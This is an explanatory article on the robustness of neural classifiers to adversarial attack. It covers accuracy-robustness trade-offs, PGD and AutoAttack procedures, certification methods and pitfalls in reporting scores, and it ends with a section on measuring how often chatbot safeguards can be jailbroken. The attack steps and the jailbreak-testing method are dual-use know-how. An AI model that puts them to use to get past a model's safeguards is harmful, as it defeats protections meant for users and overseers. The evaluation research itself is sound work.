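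The best standard classifier, which gives every input its most probable label, therefore changes its prediction almost every time. The new prediction is wrong if y is a fact that the attacker can't alter, such as the digit a sender wrote, but right if the correct label for a modified input is its most probable one. The calculation assumes no attacker is present, though, and someone who expected this attack would rely on the strong feature.

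### Counting only changes that keep a reference label

Suggala and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that the trade-off comes from the usual definition. They judge a classifier h against a reference classifier g, such as a person, and count a perturbation only if

h(x) = g(x), g(x') = g(x) and h(x') ≠ g(x)

This is the criterion behind label-preserving robust error, with g supplying the labels and the classifier's initial mistakes left out. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such an x' exists within the radius. Suggala and colleagues then look for the classifier that minimises

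test error + λ · adversarial risk

where λ sets the weight of the adversarial risk.

Suppose the reference g is the best standard classifier. Choosing h = g then minimizes test error. It also makes the adversarial risk zero, because no perturbation can change h's label without changing g's. Since both terms are at their minimum, there is no trade-off for any value of λ. In the problem constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, this classifier has a test error of about 0.05% and an adversarial risk of zero, although its ordinary robust accuracy is below 1%.

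The trade-off can return when the reference g is not the best standard classifier. Suppose g is a person who notices only the strong feature. The attack never changes this person's answer, but it makes the best standard classifier disagree with the person on about 94% of inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a test error of 5% and an adversarial risk of zero, so it has the lower total once λ exceeds about 0.05. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that such a trade-off can arise. Their result therefore removes the trade-off only if the labels people care about are also the most probable ones.

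### When several classifiers are equally accurate

If only one classifier has the lowest test error, finding it also gives an adversarial risk of zero. But several classifiers can share the lowest test error and differ on inputs that never occur without an attacker.

For example, suppose the data are the points (1, 0), labelled positive, and (−1, 0), labelled negative. One classifier uses the sign of x₁, and a second uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. Both have zero test error, but the combined objective distinguishes them. If the sign of x₁ defines the correct label, an attacker can make the second classifier wrong on both points by shifting x₂ by 0.11.

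Standard training may well find the fragile classifier. The second coordinate is always zero in the data, so gradient descent never adjusts its weight, which stays at its random starting value. Suggala and colleagues prove that with enough unused coordinates, gradient descent can produce a classifier that has the lowest possible test error but an adversarial risk of at least 95%. Even when the best classifier is unique, a classifier within two percentage points of the minimum test error can have the same risk. So training for robustness can still be necessary when there is no trade-off with accuracy.

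### The margin condition

The usual definition leads to a similar objective, test error + λ · boundary error, which equals robust test error when λ = 1. For this objective, Suggala and colleagues need an extra assumption, the margin condition. It requires that, for all inputs except a set of probability zero, some best standard classifier keeps the same label everywhere within ε of the input. This is truth proximity with the most probable label taken as the true label.

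In their example, inputs are spread evenly over two squares with sides of length 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Labels are noisy, with 70% of inputs positive in the right-hand square and 30% in the left-hand square, so the lowest possible test error is 30%. The gap between the squares has width 2, so under an ℓ∞ limit the margin condition holds up to ε = 1. Requiring robustness up to that radius therefore does not reduce the best achievable accuracy, despite the noise.

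At ε = 1.8, the attacker can push at least 40% of inputs across the boundary of any classifier that achieves the 30% test error. These all count as errors, along with 30% of the rest, so the robust test error is at least 58%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has a test error and a robust test error of 50%, so minimising robust test error would now raise the test error.

The margin condition is sufficient at λ = 1 but not necessary. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues studied two overlapping normal distributions under an ℓ2 limit in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2022). If both classes are equally common, the best standard classifier also has the lowest robust test error, even though the attacker can push many inputs across its boundary. If one class is more common, no classifier minimises both standard and robust test error, even with unlimited data and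 computing power.

A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose the classes have means 2 and −2 and standard deviation 1, 90% of inputs belong to the positive class, and the attacker can shift each input by up to 1.

| Threshold | Chosen to minimise | Test error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | test error | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| −1.10 | robust test error | 1.9% | 7.0% |

The attack has the same effect on the errors as moving each class mean towards the other by 1. The more the classes overlap, the more errors a classifier avoids by favouring the more common class, so the best threshold moves towards the rarer one. If the classes are equally common, the best threshold is 0 with or without the attack.

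Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, show that the conflict can fade when data occupy few of the available dimensions. They prove for two families of distributions that a classifier with the lowest standard error approaches the lowest robust error as the number of dimensions grows, provided the data spread out fast enough relative to the radius. Real images have some of this structure. They cite estimates of about 14 dimensions out of 784 for MNIST and 35 out of 3,072 for CIFAR10. However, the example with two points shows that other equally accurate classifiers of such data can be fragile.

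### How far apart differently labelled images are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether the classes in four image collections are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. For each image, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the closest training image with a different label. The collections include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

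| Collection | Common radius | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Apart from a few images, all the distances are more than twice the radius, so the balls around differently labelled images don't overlap. SVHN includes a duplicated image with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples to get the figure of 0.094. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

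Because of this separation, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust on these images. Let 2r be the smallest distance between images with different labels, and let the classifier give every input the label of the closest image in the collection. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still more than r from every image with another label, so its label stays the same. For the CIFAR10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the common radius.

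This classifier already has the correct label of every image in the collection, but a trained network has to label new ones. A new picture of a cat might be 0.3 from the closest dog in the training set and 0.5 from the closest cat, so copying the label of the nearest image would give the wrong answer even though the classes are well separated. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this problem misalignment and requires each class to be tightly clustered as well as separated. The measurements also can't rule out closer pairs among images outside the collections. Yang and colleagues reply that such pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

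Separation also doesn't show that every input in a ball keeps its true label. MNIST images with different labels are more than 0.6 apart, yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the true label of some digits while staying within a radius of 0.3. Yang and colleagues' result therefore concerns the usual criterion, and under that criterion it weakens the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these datasets. The problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed isn't a counterexample to this result, because it uses normal distributions, which have no gap between them.

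### TRADES and the price of each improvement

If an accurate and robust classifier exists, the observed drop in accuracy must come from training. A method called TRADES is based on the objective introduced earlier from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Developers balance test error against boundary error by setting 1/λ, the weight of the objective's stability term.

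For each CIFAR10 image, the training program adds a tiny random change, then takes ten steps that increase the disagreement between the predictions for the original and changed images, keeping the change within the radius. It then adjusts the network to reduce the sum of the correctness and stability terms. If the stability term has a small weight, the network can keep its boundary close to the data when that improves accuracy. A larger weight pushes the boundary away from the data, even if this causes some mistakes. The table shows the results for one network design at a radius of 0.031, with robust test error measured with a 20-step attack.

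| Weight 1/λ | Test error | Boundary error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 18 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowers accuracy by 0.25 points and raises robust accuracy by 4.6.

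A better method can also improve both accuracy and robust accuracy. On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 had 88.64% accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. The conflict in the table therefore comes from one training recipe and does not establish a limit for all classifiers.

Training also uses a smooth loss in place of the error itself. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) discusses a case where this fails for many common losses. Suppose two equally common classes are both spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. A classifier whose score is slightly negative at the centre and slightly positive everywhere else has a loss close to the minimum. But the attacker can move any input to the centre or away from it, so the robust test error is 100%, compared with 50% for a constant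 classifier. Such cases are unusual, and for data with a probability density they arise only when the best robust classifier is not essentially unique.

### What limited data explains

Much of the accuracy lost in robust training is due to a failure to generalise. Yang and colleagues found the same large gap between performance on training and test images as Schmidt and colleagues, and narrowed it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES raised accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR10, it raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% with almost no change in accuracy. These gains show that the networks had not already reached a limit set by the data.

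More data can also ease the trade-off. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, a 2026 paper, lists extra unlabelled images among the methods that do this. TRADES can use these images directly in its stability term because that term doesn't involve the label.

With very little data, training for robustness can improve ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues observed this most clearly on MNIST, where the perturbed images acted as additional training examples. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and the robust networks eventually became less accurate than the standard ones. A larger training set can therefore make the loss of accuracy from robust training look bigger, because standard networks improve faster as data is added.

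### A formula for accuracy and stability

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, proposes a formula that would predict when accuracy and robustness conflict. Let A be the accuracy on unmodified inputs, and suppose each input undergoes one fixed perturbation. A* is the share of predictions that stay the same, and Ã is the share of perturbed inputs that get the original input's correct label. The formula can be written as

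Ã = A·A* + (1 − A)·(1 − A*)

With two classes, a prediction is right after the perturbation if it was right and stayed the same, or if it was wrong and changed. If right and wrong predictions are equally likely to change, the probabilities multiply, which gives the two terms. For A = 0.9 and A* = 0.8, the result is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

Liu states the formula for any number of classes, assuming only that all classes are equally common in both the data and the predictions. That assumption isn't enough when there are more than two classes, because a wrong prediction that changes is often still wrong. For example, if a classifier guesses at random among ten classes and guesses again after the perturbation, A, A* and Ã are all 0.1, but the formula gives 0.82.

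Even with two classes, the formula requires independence. For example, when A = 0.9 and A* = 0.8, Ã is 0.7 if the changes affect only correct predictions, but 0.9 if they correct every mistake and make an equal number of correct predictions wrong.

An attacker who can choose the perturbation would not choose one that corrects a mistake. If A* is now the share of inputs on which the classifier is stable over all of S(x), robust accuracy is the share classified both correctly and stably. This is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if correctness and stability are independent, and can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8 if they are not.

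The missing 0.02 matters for Liu's conclusion that higher accuracy reduces Ã whenever A* is below 1/2. At A* = 0.4, raising accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers Ã from 0.44 to 0.42, because the perturbation has fewer mistakes to correct. Against an attacker who chooses the perturbation, the same improvement raises robust accuracy from 0.32 to 0.36. The formula therefore doesn't show that accuracy conflicts with worst-case robustness.

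### The gap in current image models

Robust image networks are still less accurate than the best standard ones. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 label 82% to 94% of unmodified images correctly, while the standard reference network reaches 99.44%. On ImageNet, a leading robust network with 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 has an accuracy of 78.80% on unmodified images, compared with 93.58% for the standard reference. Differences in network design or training data may explain part of these gaps, so *VanillaBench* also compares robust networks with standard ones of the same design.

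Accuracy and robustness have nevertheless improved together. In 2022, Javanmard and Mehrabi reported that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR10 without additional data was 60%, with an ordinary accuracy of 85%. The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with synthetic data, reached 73.71% robust accuracy at the same radius and 93.68% ordinary accuracy.

Networks of the same design can also differ in both accuracy and robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* includes two robust Swin-B networks for ImageNet, each with 87.8 million parameters. One has 75.3% accuracy and 38.8% robust accuracy, and the other has 79.1% and 53.1%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that achieves higher accuracy and robust accuracy than earlier methods on three image datasets.

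Whether a change to training trades robustness for accuracy can depend on the network. Hou and Liu increased the share of unmodified images used to train two CIFAR10 networks. In the smaller network, accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77% and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.45% to 44.85%. In the larger one, accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, but robust accuracy fell from 48.27% to 46.63%.

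## How robust test error is measured and reported

To compute robust test error exactly, a tester has to find the worst permitted replacement for every test input. A formula gives this replacement for linear classifiers, but not for neural networks. Most networks contain many units that either pass on a weighted sum or output zero, depending on the sum's sign. For any fixed pattern of active units, the network is linear and the worst replacement is easy to find. But if the permitted changes can switch 100 units on or off, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns to check. Programs that rule out most patterns early can finish this search for small networks, but rarely for large ones.

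Testers therefore bound the error from two sides. An attack searches S(x) for an error. Every error it finds is real, but it may miss some, so the share of test inputs where it finds one is a lower bound on robust test error. A certificate is a proof about every input in S(x). If it shows that the model gives them all the label y, no attack on x can succeed, so the share of test inputs without such a proof is an upper bound.

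Suppose that, out of 1,000 test inputs, an attack produces errors on 300, including those the classifier already got wrong. Proofs rule out errors on another 550, and 150 remain undecided. The robust test error is then between 30% and 45%. If a stronger attack causes errors on 60 of the undecided inputs and a better proof method rules them out on 50 others, the range narrows to between 36% and 40%.

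Most published scores come from attacks alone. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. For one CIFAR10 network, RobustBench lists both an accuracy under attack of 32.64% and a proven lower bound of 32.24%, so the network's robust test error is between 67.36% and 67.76%. This network is a poor classifier, however, and labels only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly. RobustBench lists no proven bound for its top-ranked networks.

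### Searching for errors

The basic attack on image classifiers is projected gradient search, usually called PGD. For an ℓ∞ limit, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image or a random point in S(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether a higher or a lower value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
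4. Move any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Stop if the prediction is wrong. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

If a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the radius is 8, its permitted range is 92 to 108. If the search starts at 105 and moves up by 2 each time, the pixel goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection changes to 108.

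*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses either 20 or 100 steps, each a tenth of the radius. Twenty steps are just enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. The search climbs towards a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest, so testers often repeat it from several random starting points and count the input as broken if any run succeeds.

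As in robust training, the search follows a smooth loss because the error provides no useful gradient. But the image with the highest loss is not always misclassified. In a problem with ten classes, one modified image might give the correct label a probability of 0.30 and each other label about 0.08. The prediction is then right, although the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20. Another image might give the correct label 0.45 and one rival 0.50, which makes the prediction wrong at a loss of only 0.80. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, call changes that raise the loss but do not change the predicted label "pseudo-attacks". The search can instead minimise the correct label's score minus the highest other score, which is negative exactly when the prediction is wrong.

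### Combining attacks

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs several attacks with the same settings for every dataset and network, so testers can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks that currently make up AutoAttack.

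| Part | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | gradient search that adjusts its own step size and accepts any error |
| Targeted APGD | the same search with a loss based on score gaps, aimed at one wrong label at a time |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the shortest change that reaches a chosen wrong label |
| Square Attack | tries random changes to square regions, using the network's scores but no gradients |

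An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly before any attack and all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks helps because those with similar success rates can succeed on different inputs. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of inputs, and both succeed on the same 30%, together they succeed on 50%.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses 50 CIFAR10 images to show how robust accuracy is calculated. The network labelled 46 correctly. APGD with cross-entropy loss made it misclassify 19 of those, leaving 27. A second APGD run with a different loss caused one more error, leaving 26 of the 50 images, or a robust accuracy of 52%. An ordinary PGD attack had given 58%.

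The difference between attacks can be much larger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR10 network with 51.31% accuracy after a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255 and 42.43% after AutoAttack. The PGD result alone would understate the robust test error by almost nine percentage points.

### When a search fails on a weak network

An attack can fail because there is no error to find or because the network gives it no useful gradient to follow. A network can lack a useful gradient by accident. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a score 2 higher than the other, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction, so the robust test error stays the same. But the gap is now 200, the computer rounds the probability to 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes. PGD then stops moving,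 and the network looks robust. Targeted APGD avoids this problem because its loss divides one score gap by another, which cancels the factor of 100.

Other obstacles are harder to cancel. Croce and colleagues generally accept a defence into RobustBench only if its gradients are not zero almost everywhere, it uses no randomness, and it doesn't solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without removing the errors. Even so, some entries have needed corrections after researchers adapted an attack to the defence. RobustBench prints both figures:

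| Defence on CIFAR10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE, which adds a differential equation to an existing network | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer | 18.50% | 7.40% |

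Testers corrected the result for Stable Neural ODE by running APGD on the existing network that the defence had started from and submitting the resulting images to the defended network. Some of these images caused errors that AutoAttack had missed, even though it had full access to the defended network. This is hardness inversion, which, as mentioned earlier, is a sign of an incomplete search.

Another way to check an attack search is to run it at a large radius. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that image one label, so its robust accuracy on a balanced test set with ten classes cannot exceed 10%. If the measured robust accuracy is 40%, the search has missed errors on at least 30% of the images.

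Attacks can be meaningfully compared only if they have the same constraint set. For one CIFAR10 network, Wei and colleagues report 62.37% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.20% under CW-10, a ten-step attack. If both attacks had the same constraint set, AutoAttack missed errors on at least 16% of the images. But the paper specifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for AutoAttack and lists no radius among the settings for CW-10, so CW-10 may have made larger changes to the images.

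### Proving that no error exists

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, distinguish complete proof methods, which certify every robust input, from incomplete ones, which never certify an input wrongly but may leave robust inputs undecided. Incomplete methods are usually much faster.

Bound propagation is the most common incomplete method. It replaces each input value with its permitted range and works out, layer by layer, the range that every later value must lie in. Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.2) and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.1, so x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The network computes

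a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, x₁ + x₂), s = b − a − 0.1

and predicts "positive" if s is above 0. The range for a is 0.1 to 0.5, and the range for b is 0.5 to 0.9. The smallest value that these ranges allow for s is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the method can't certify the input.

The prediction is stable. For these inputs, b − a = 2x₂, so s is never below 0.1. The method failed to show this because it combined the largest a, which requires x₁ = 0.6, with the smallest b, which requires x₁ = 0.4. More precise methods track how a and b depend on the inputs, but they require more computation. At a radius of 0.05, even the simple ranges are enough to show stability, since they put s at 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 or more. Developers can also train networks to keep these bounds tight, but this usually lowers accuracy considerably.

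Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It builds a new classifier that adds normally distributed noise to the input many times and returns the label the original network gives most often. If that label has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, and p is above 1/2, the new classifier's prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A radius of 0.5 requires p = 97.7%.

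Moving the centre of the noise by a distance r reduces the winning label's probability fastest when a flat boundary separates that label from the rest and the move is straight towards the boundary. The probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), and it reaches 1/2 when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). It falls more slowly for any other boundary.

The tester has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 0.95. More noise allows larger radii but also makes the images harder to recognise. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still be easy to attack.

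Both methods prove only that a prediction is stable, so an input counts toward certified accuracy only if its prediction also matches the recorded label. In the case with 1,000 inputs, the methods might prove that 600 predictions are stable, but 50 of those might be wrong. Those 50 belong with the 300 errors, so the certified accuracy is 55%, not 60%.

### A cap from overlapping classes

Zhang and Sun argue that no training method can raise certified accuracy above a certain limit, because some inputs have no certain label. They show a photograph that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. Even the best classifier sometimes gets such inputs wrong, and the resulting minimum error rate is called the Bayes error.

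Requiring robustness raises the minimum possible error. A classifier that is right everywhere in the ball around an input is also right at a random point in that ball. A classifier's robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the best possible accuracy on blurred data, in which each input has moved to a random point in its ball but kept its label. Blurring tends to lower this best possible accuracy by making classes overlap more.

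In one dimension, we can calculate the effect of a worst-case attacker exactly. Suppose negative inputs are spread evenly from −1.8 to 0.2 and positive inputs from −0.2 to 1.8, with both classes equally common. A threshold at 0 gives the lowest possible test error, 10%. An attacker who can shift inputs by up to 0.3 can also cause errors on positive inputs between 0 and 0.3 and negative inputs between −0.3 and 0, which raises the error to 25%. No other classifier does better under this attack, so the highest possible robust accuracy is 75%.

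Zhang and Sun estimate that robust accuracy on CIFAR10 is capped at 67.49% for every classifier, certified or not. The best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so the estimate suggests that certified training has little room left to improve. However, the leading network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255. If the cap refers to that radius or a smaller one, either the attack missed errors on at least 6% of the images or the cap is too low. The cap could plausibly be too low, because it depends on an estimate of the distribution of images, and nobody knows the true distribution. Yang and colleagues' finding that differently labelled CIFAR10 images lie far apart also suggests that the cap is too low.

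### What an attack success rate counts

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. They usually attack only the inputs that the network classifies correctly, because the others are already errors. If accuracy is 90% and the attack succeeds on 40% of the correctly classified inputs, robust accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% and the robust test error is at least 46%. The same 40% can correspond to a different robust accuracy if the success rate is calculated differently.

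| What the 40% counts | Robust accuracy when ordinary accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|
| New errors, as a share of inputs classified correctly at first | 54% |
| New errors, as a share of all inputs | 50% |
| All errors under attack, including the original ones, as a share of all inputs | 60% |
| Changed decisions, as a share of all inputs | between 50% and 60% |

The last row is a range because the count of changed decisions excludes mistakes that the attacker can't alter, and these may be anywhere from none to all of the original 10%.

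A network can have both a lower attack success rate and lower robust accuracy than another. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, one CIFAR10 network had 72.11% ordinary accuracy and 60.36% under AutoAttack, so the attack succeeded on 16.29% of the correctly classified images. Another had 80.20% and 64.69%, for a success rate of 19.34%. The second network is right more often both with and without an attack. The first has a lower attack success rate partly because it classifies fewer images correctly to begin with.

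The denominator can also change within a paper. Wei and colleagues define robust accuracy as a share of the whole test set in their main experiments. When they test a network on images made to fool a different one, they divide by the number of images the tested network classifies correctly before the attack. One network scores 94.65% this way. If it is the one listed elsewhere in the paper with 82.49% ordinary accuracy, it withstands the attack on about 78% of all test images.

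An attack aimed at one particular wrong label can have a low success rate even when robust test error is high. Suppose an attacker can make a network mistake a certain cat for a dog, but for nothing else. With ten classes, a tester who picks one wrong label at random has a one in nine chance of picking "dog". To measure robust test error with targeted attacks, the tester has to try every wrong label and count the input as an error if any attempt succeeds. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that a reported targeted result may be either the average over all pairs of classes or the result for the hardest pair. In their experiments, forcing a particular label required only slightly larger changes than causing any error, and the difference shrank as image resolution rose.

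### Sampling error

For an error rate p measured on n independent test inputs, the usual 95% margin for the error on new inputs is

± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a robust error of 30%, the margin of error is ±2.8 percentage points for 1,000 inputs and ±0.9 for 10,000. Attacks take a lot of computation, so researchers often use only part of the test set. The 50-image demonstration gave 52%, while the same network scores 59.53% on the full ranking. The two results are compatible because the margin for 50 images is about ±14 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests a quarter of the images, for a margin of about ±1.8 points, and leaves out the FAB attack. Its scores are about half a point above those on RobustBench.

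Errors that an attack misses are a separate problem. They always make the network look better, and testing more images does not reduce them.

When two networks are tested on the same images, the margin of error on the difference between their robust test errors depends on how often exactly one of them withstands the attack. If that happens on 4% of 10,000 images, the margin is about ±0.4 points. Treating the results as two independent samples would give about ±1.2 points for networks at the top of the CIFAR10 ranking. A lead of half a point can therefore be meaningful, but confirming it requires both networks' results on each image.

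### Current scores

In April 2026, the top CIFAR10 entry on RobustBench for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 was still the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* found no entry newer than 2024 in any of the four rankings it examined. The table gives the top entry in each ranking. The first three scores are the lowest known under any attack, and the ImageNet score is from AutoAttack alone.

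| Images | Norm and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust test error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 26.29% |
| CIFAR10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 15.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 57.34% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 37.88% |

*VanillaBench* ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, which changes the order. It lists a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR10, with 75.28%, although that network's best known score is 73.10%.

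The ranking also omits some stronger results. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 95.76% ordinary accuracy, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, on a mixture of real and synthetic images. Their networks also reached 86.06% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. These scores exceed those in the table, but an adapted attack might lower them.

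Robust accuracy has improved substantially since the first robust networks. RobustBench lists the 2018 entry from Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%, nearly 30 points below the current leader. It also lists four proposed defences that have robust accuracy of 1.35% or less, compared with 0% for the undefended network.

### How large a region each class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues looked for a geometric reason why these scores remain low. For each class, they studied the region of all possible images to which a network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. Then they estimated the region's dimension from the variances λⱼ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

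dimension = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

The result is 2 if the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the rest, and 3,072 if they vary equally in all 3,072 directions.

In an undefended CIFAR10 network, the region assigned to a class had a dimension of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. The region for "cat" therefore extends in almost every direction, and most samples from it look like noise. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower dimensions. The most robust networks had dimensions of about 250, and a few samples from their lowest-dimensional classes looked like recognisable horses, dogs or deer.

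A simplified model suggests why a region's dimension might matter. For a random image and a region of dimension d in a space of D dimensions, each of the D − d directions in which the region has no extent adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance between them, because 1/6 is the expected squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a very thin region to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. A larger region is therefore closer to any given image, so a smaller change reaches it.

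The evidence from real networks is a correlation, and the 0.9 cut-off makes it harder to interpret. Robust networks usually assign their correct predictions on test images a probability of 60% to 70%, while standard networks often exceed 95%. The cut-off therefore selects unusually confident predictions from robust networks but ordinary ones from standard networks. Multiplying a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 would also enlarge the region without changing any predictions or the robust test error. Comparing the networks at several cut-offs, or after adjusting them all to the same typical confidence, would show how much of the correlation depends on the choice of cut-off.

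### Language models

A language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative has recorded labels, and robust test error applies to it unchanged. An open question to a chatbot usually has no single correct answer to compare with. Tests of a chatbot's safeguards instead start from a list of harmful requests and check whether an attacker can obtain an answer that fulfils them. The nearest equivalent of robust test error is

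(1/n) · Σᵢ max { J(rᵢ, h(x')) : x' ∈ S }

where rᵢ is a request, h(x') is the model's answer to the prompt x', and J is a judge, either a person or a program, that returns 1 if the answer fulfils the request and 0 if it does not. The judge has to compare the answer with the original request. If a rewritten prompt has become harmless and the model answers it harmlessly, the attacker has gained nothing, but a judge that only checks whether the model refused would count a success.

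The set S usually contains every prompt the attacker could send. No search can cover all of these prompts, and a certificate would have to. A model that withstands every prompt in a test could still have a worst-case error of 100%, so a reported success rate applies only to the attacks tested and the budget they were given. For this reason, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports the average number of queries and tokens (pieces of text) alongside the success rate.

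Robey uses JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. At a success rate of 30%, the sampling margin for a set this size is ±9 percentage points. This margin applies only if the behaviours are a random sample from a larger population of requests, but they were chosen with reference to a company's usage policies.

Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 64%. Two testers can therefore report 5% and 64% for the same model and prompts if one allows a single attempt per prompt and the other allows 20.

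The judge also makes errors. Robey compared six automatic judges on 100 prompts and answers, taking the majority vote of three experts as correct, and measured how often each judge flagged a harmless answer or missed a harmful one. Both kinds of error affect the score. Suppose 30% of the answers are harmful. A judge that misses 10% of the harmful answers and flags 5% of the harmless ones reports 27% + 3.5% = 30.5% as harmful. A judge that misses 5% and flags 20% reports 28.5% + 14% = 42.5%, so the model looks much weaker on the same answers.

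Repeated attempts magnify false alarms in particular. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 20 harmless answers for 64% of requests. A model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on most requests. People can remove these false alarms by checking the flagged answers, but they also have to read a sample of the rest to find harmful answers that the judge missed.
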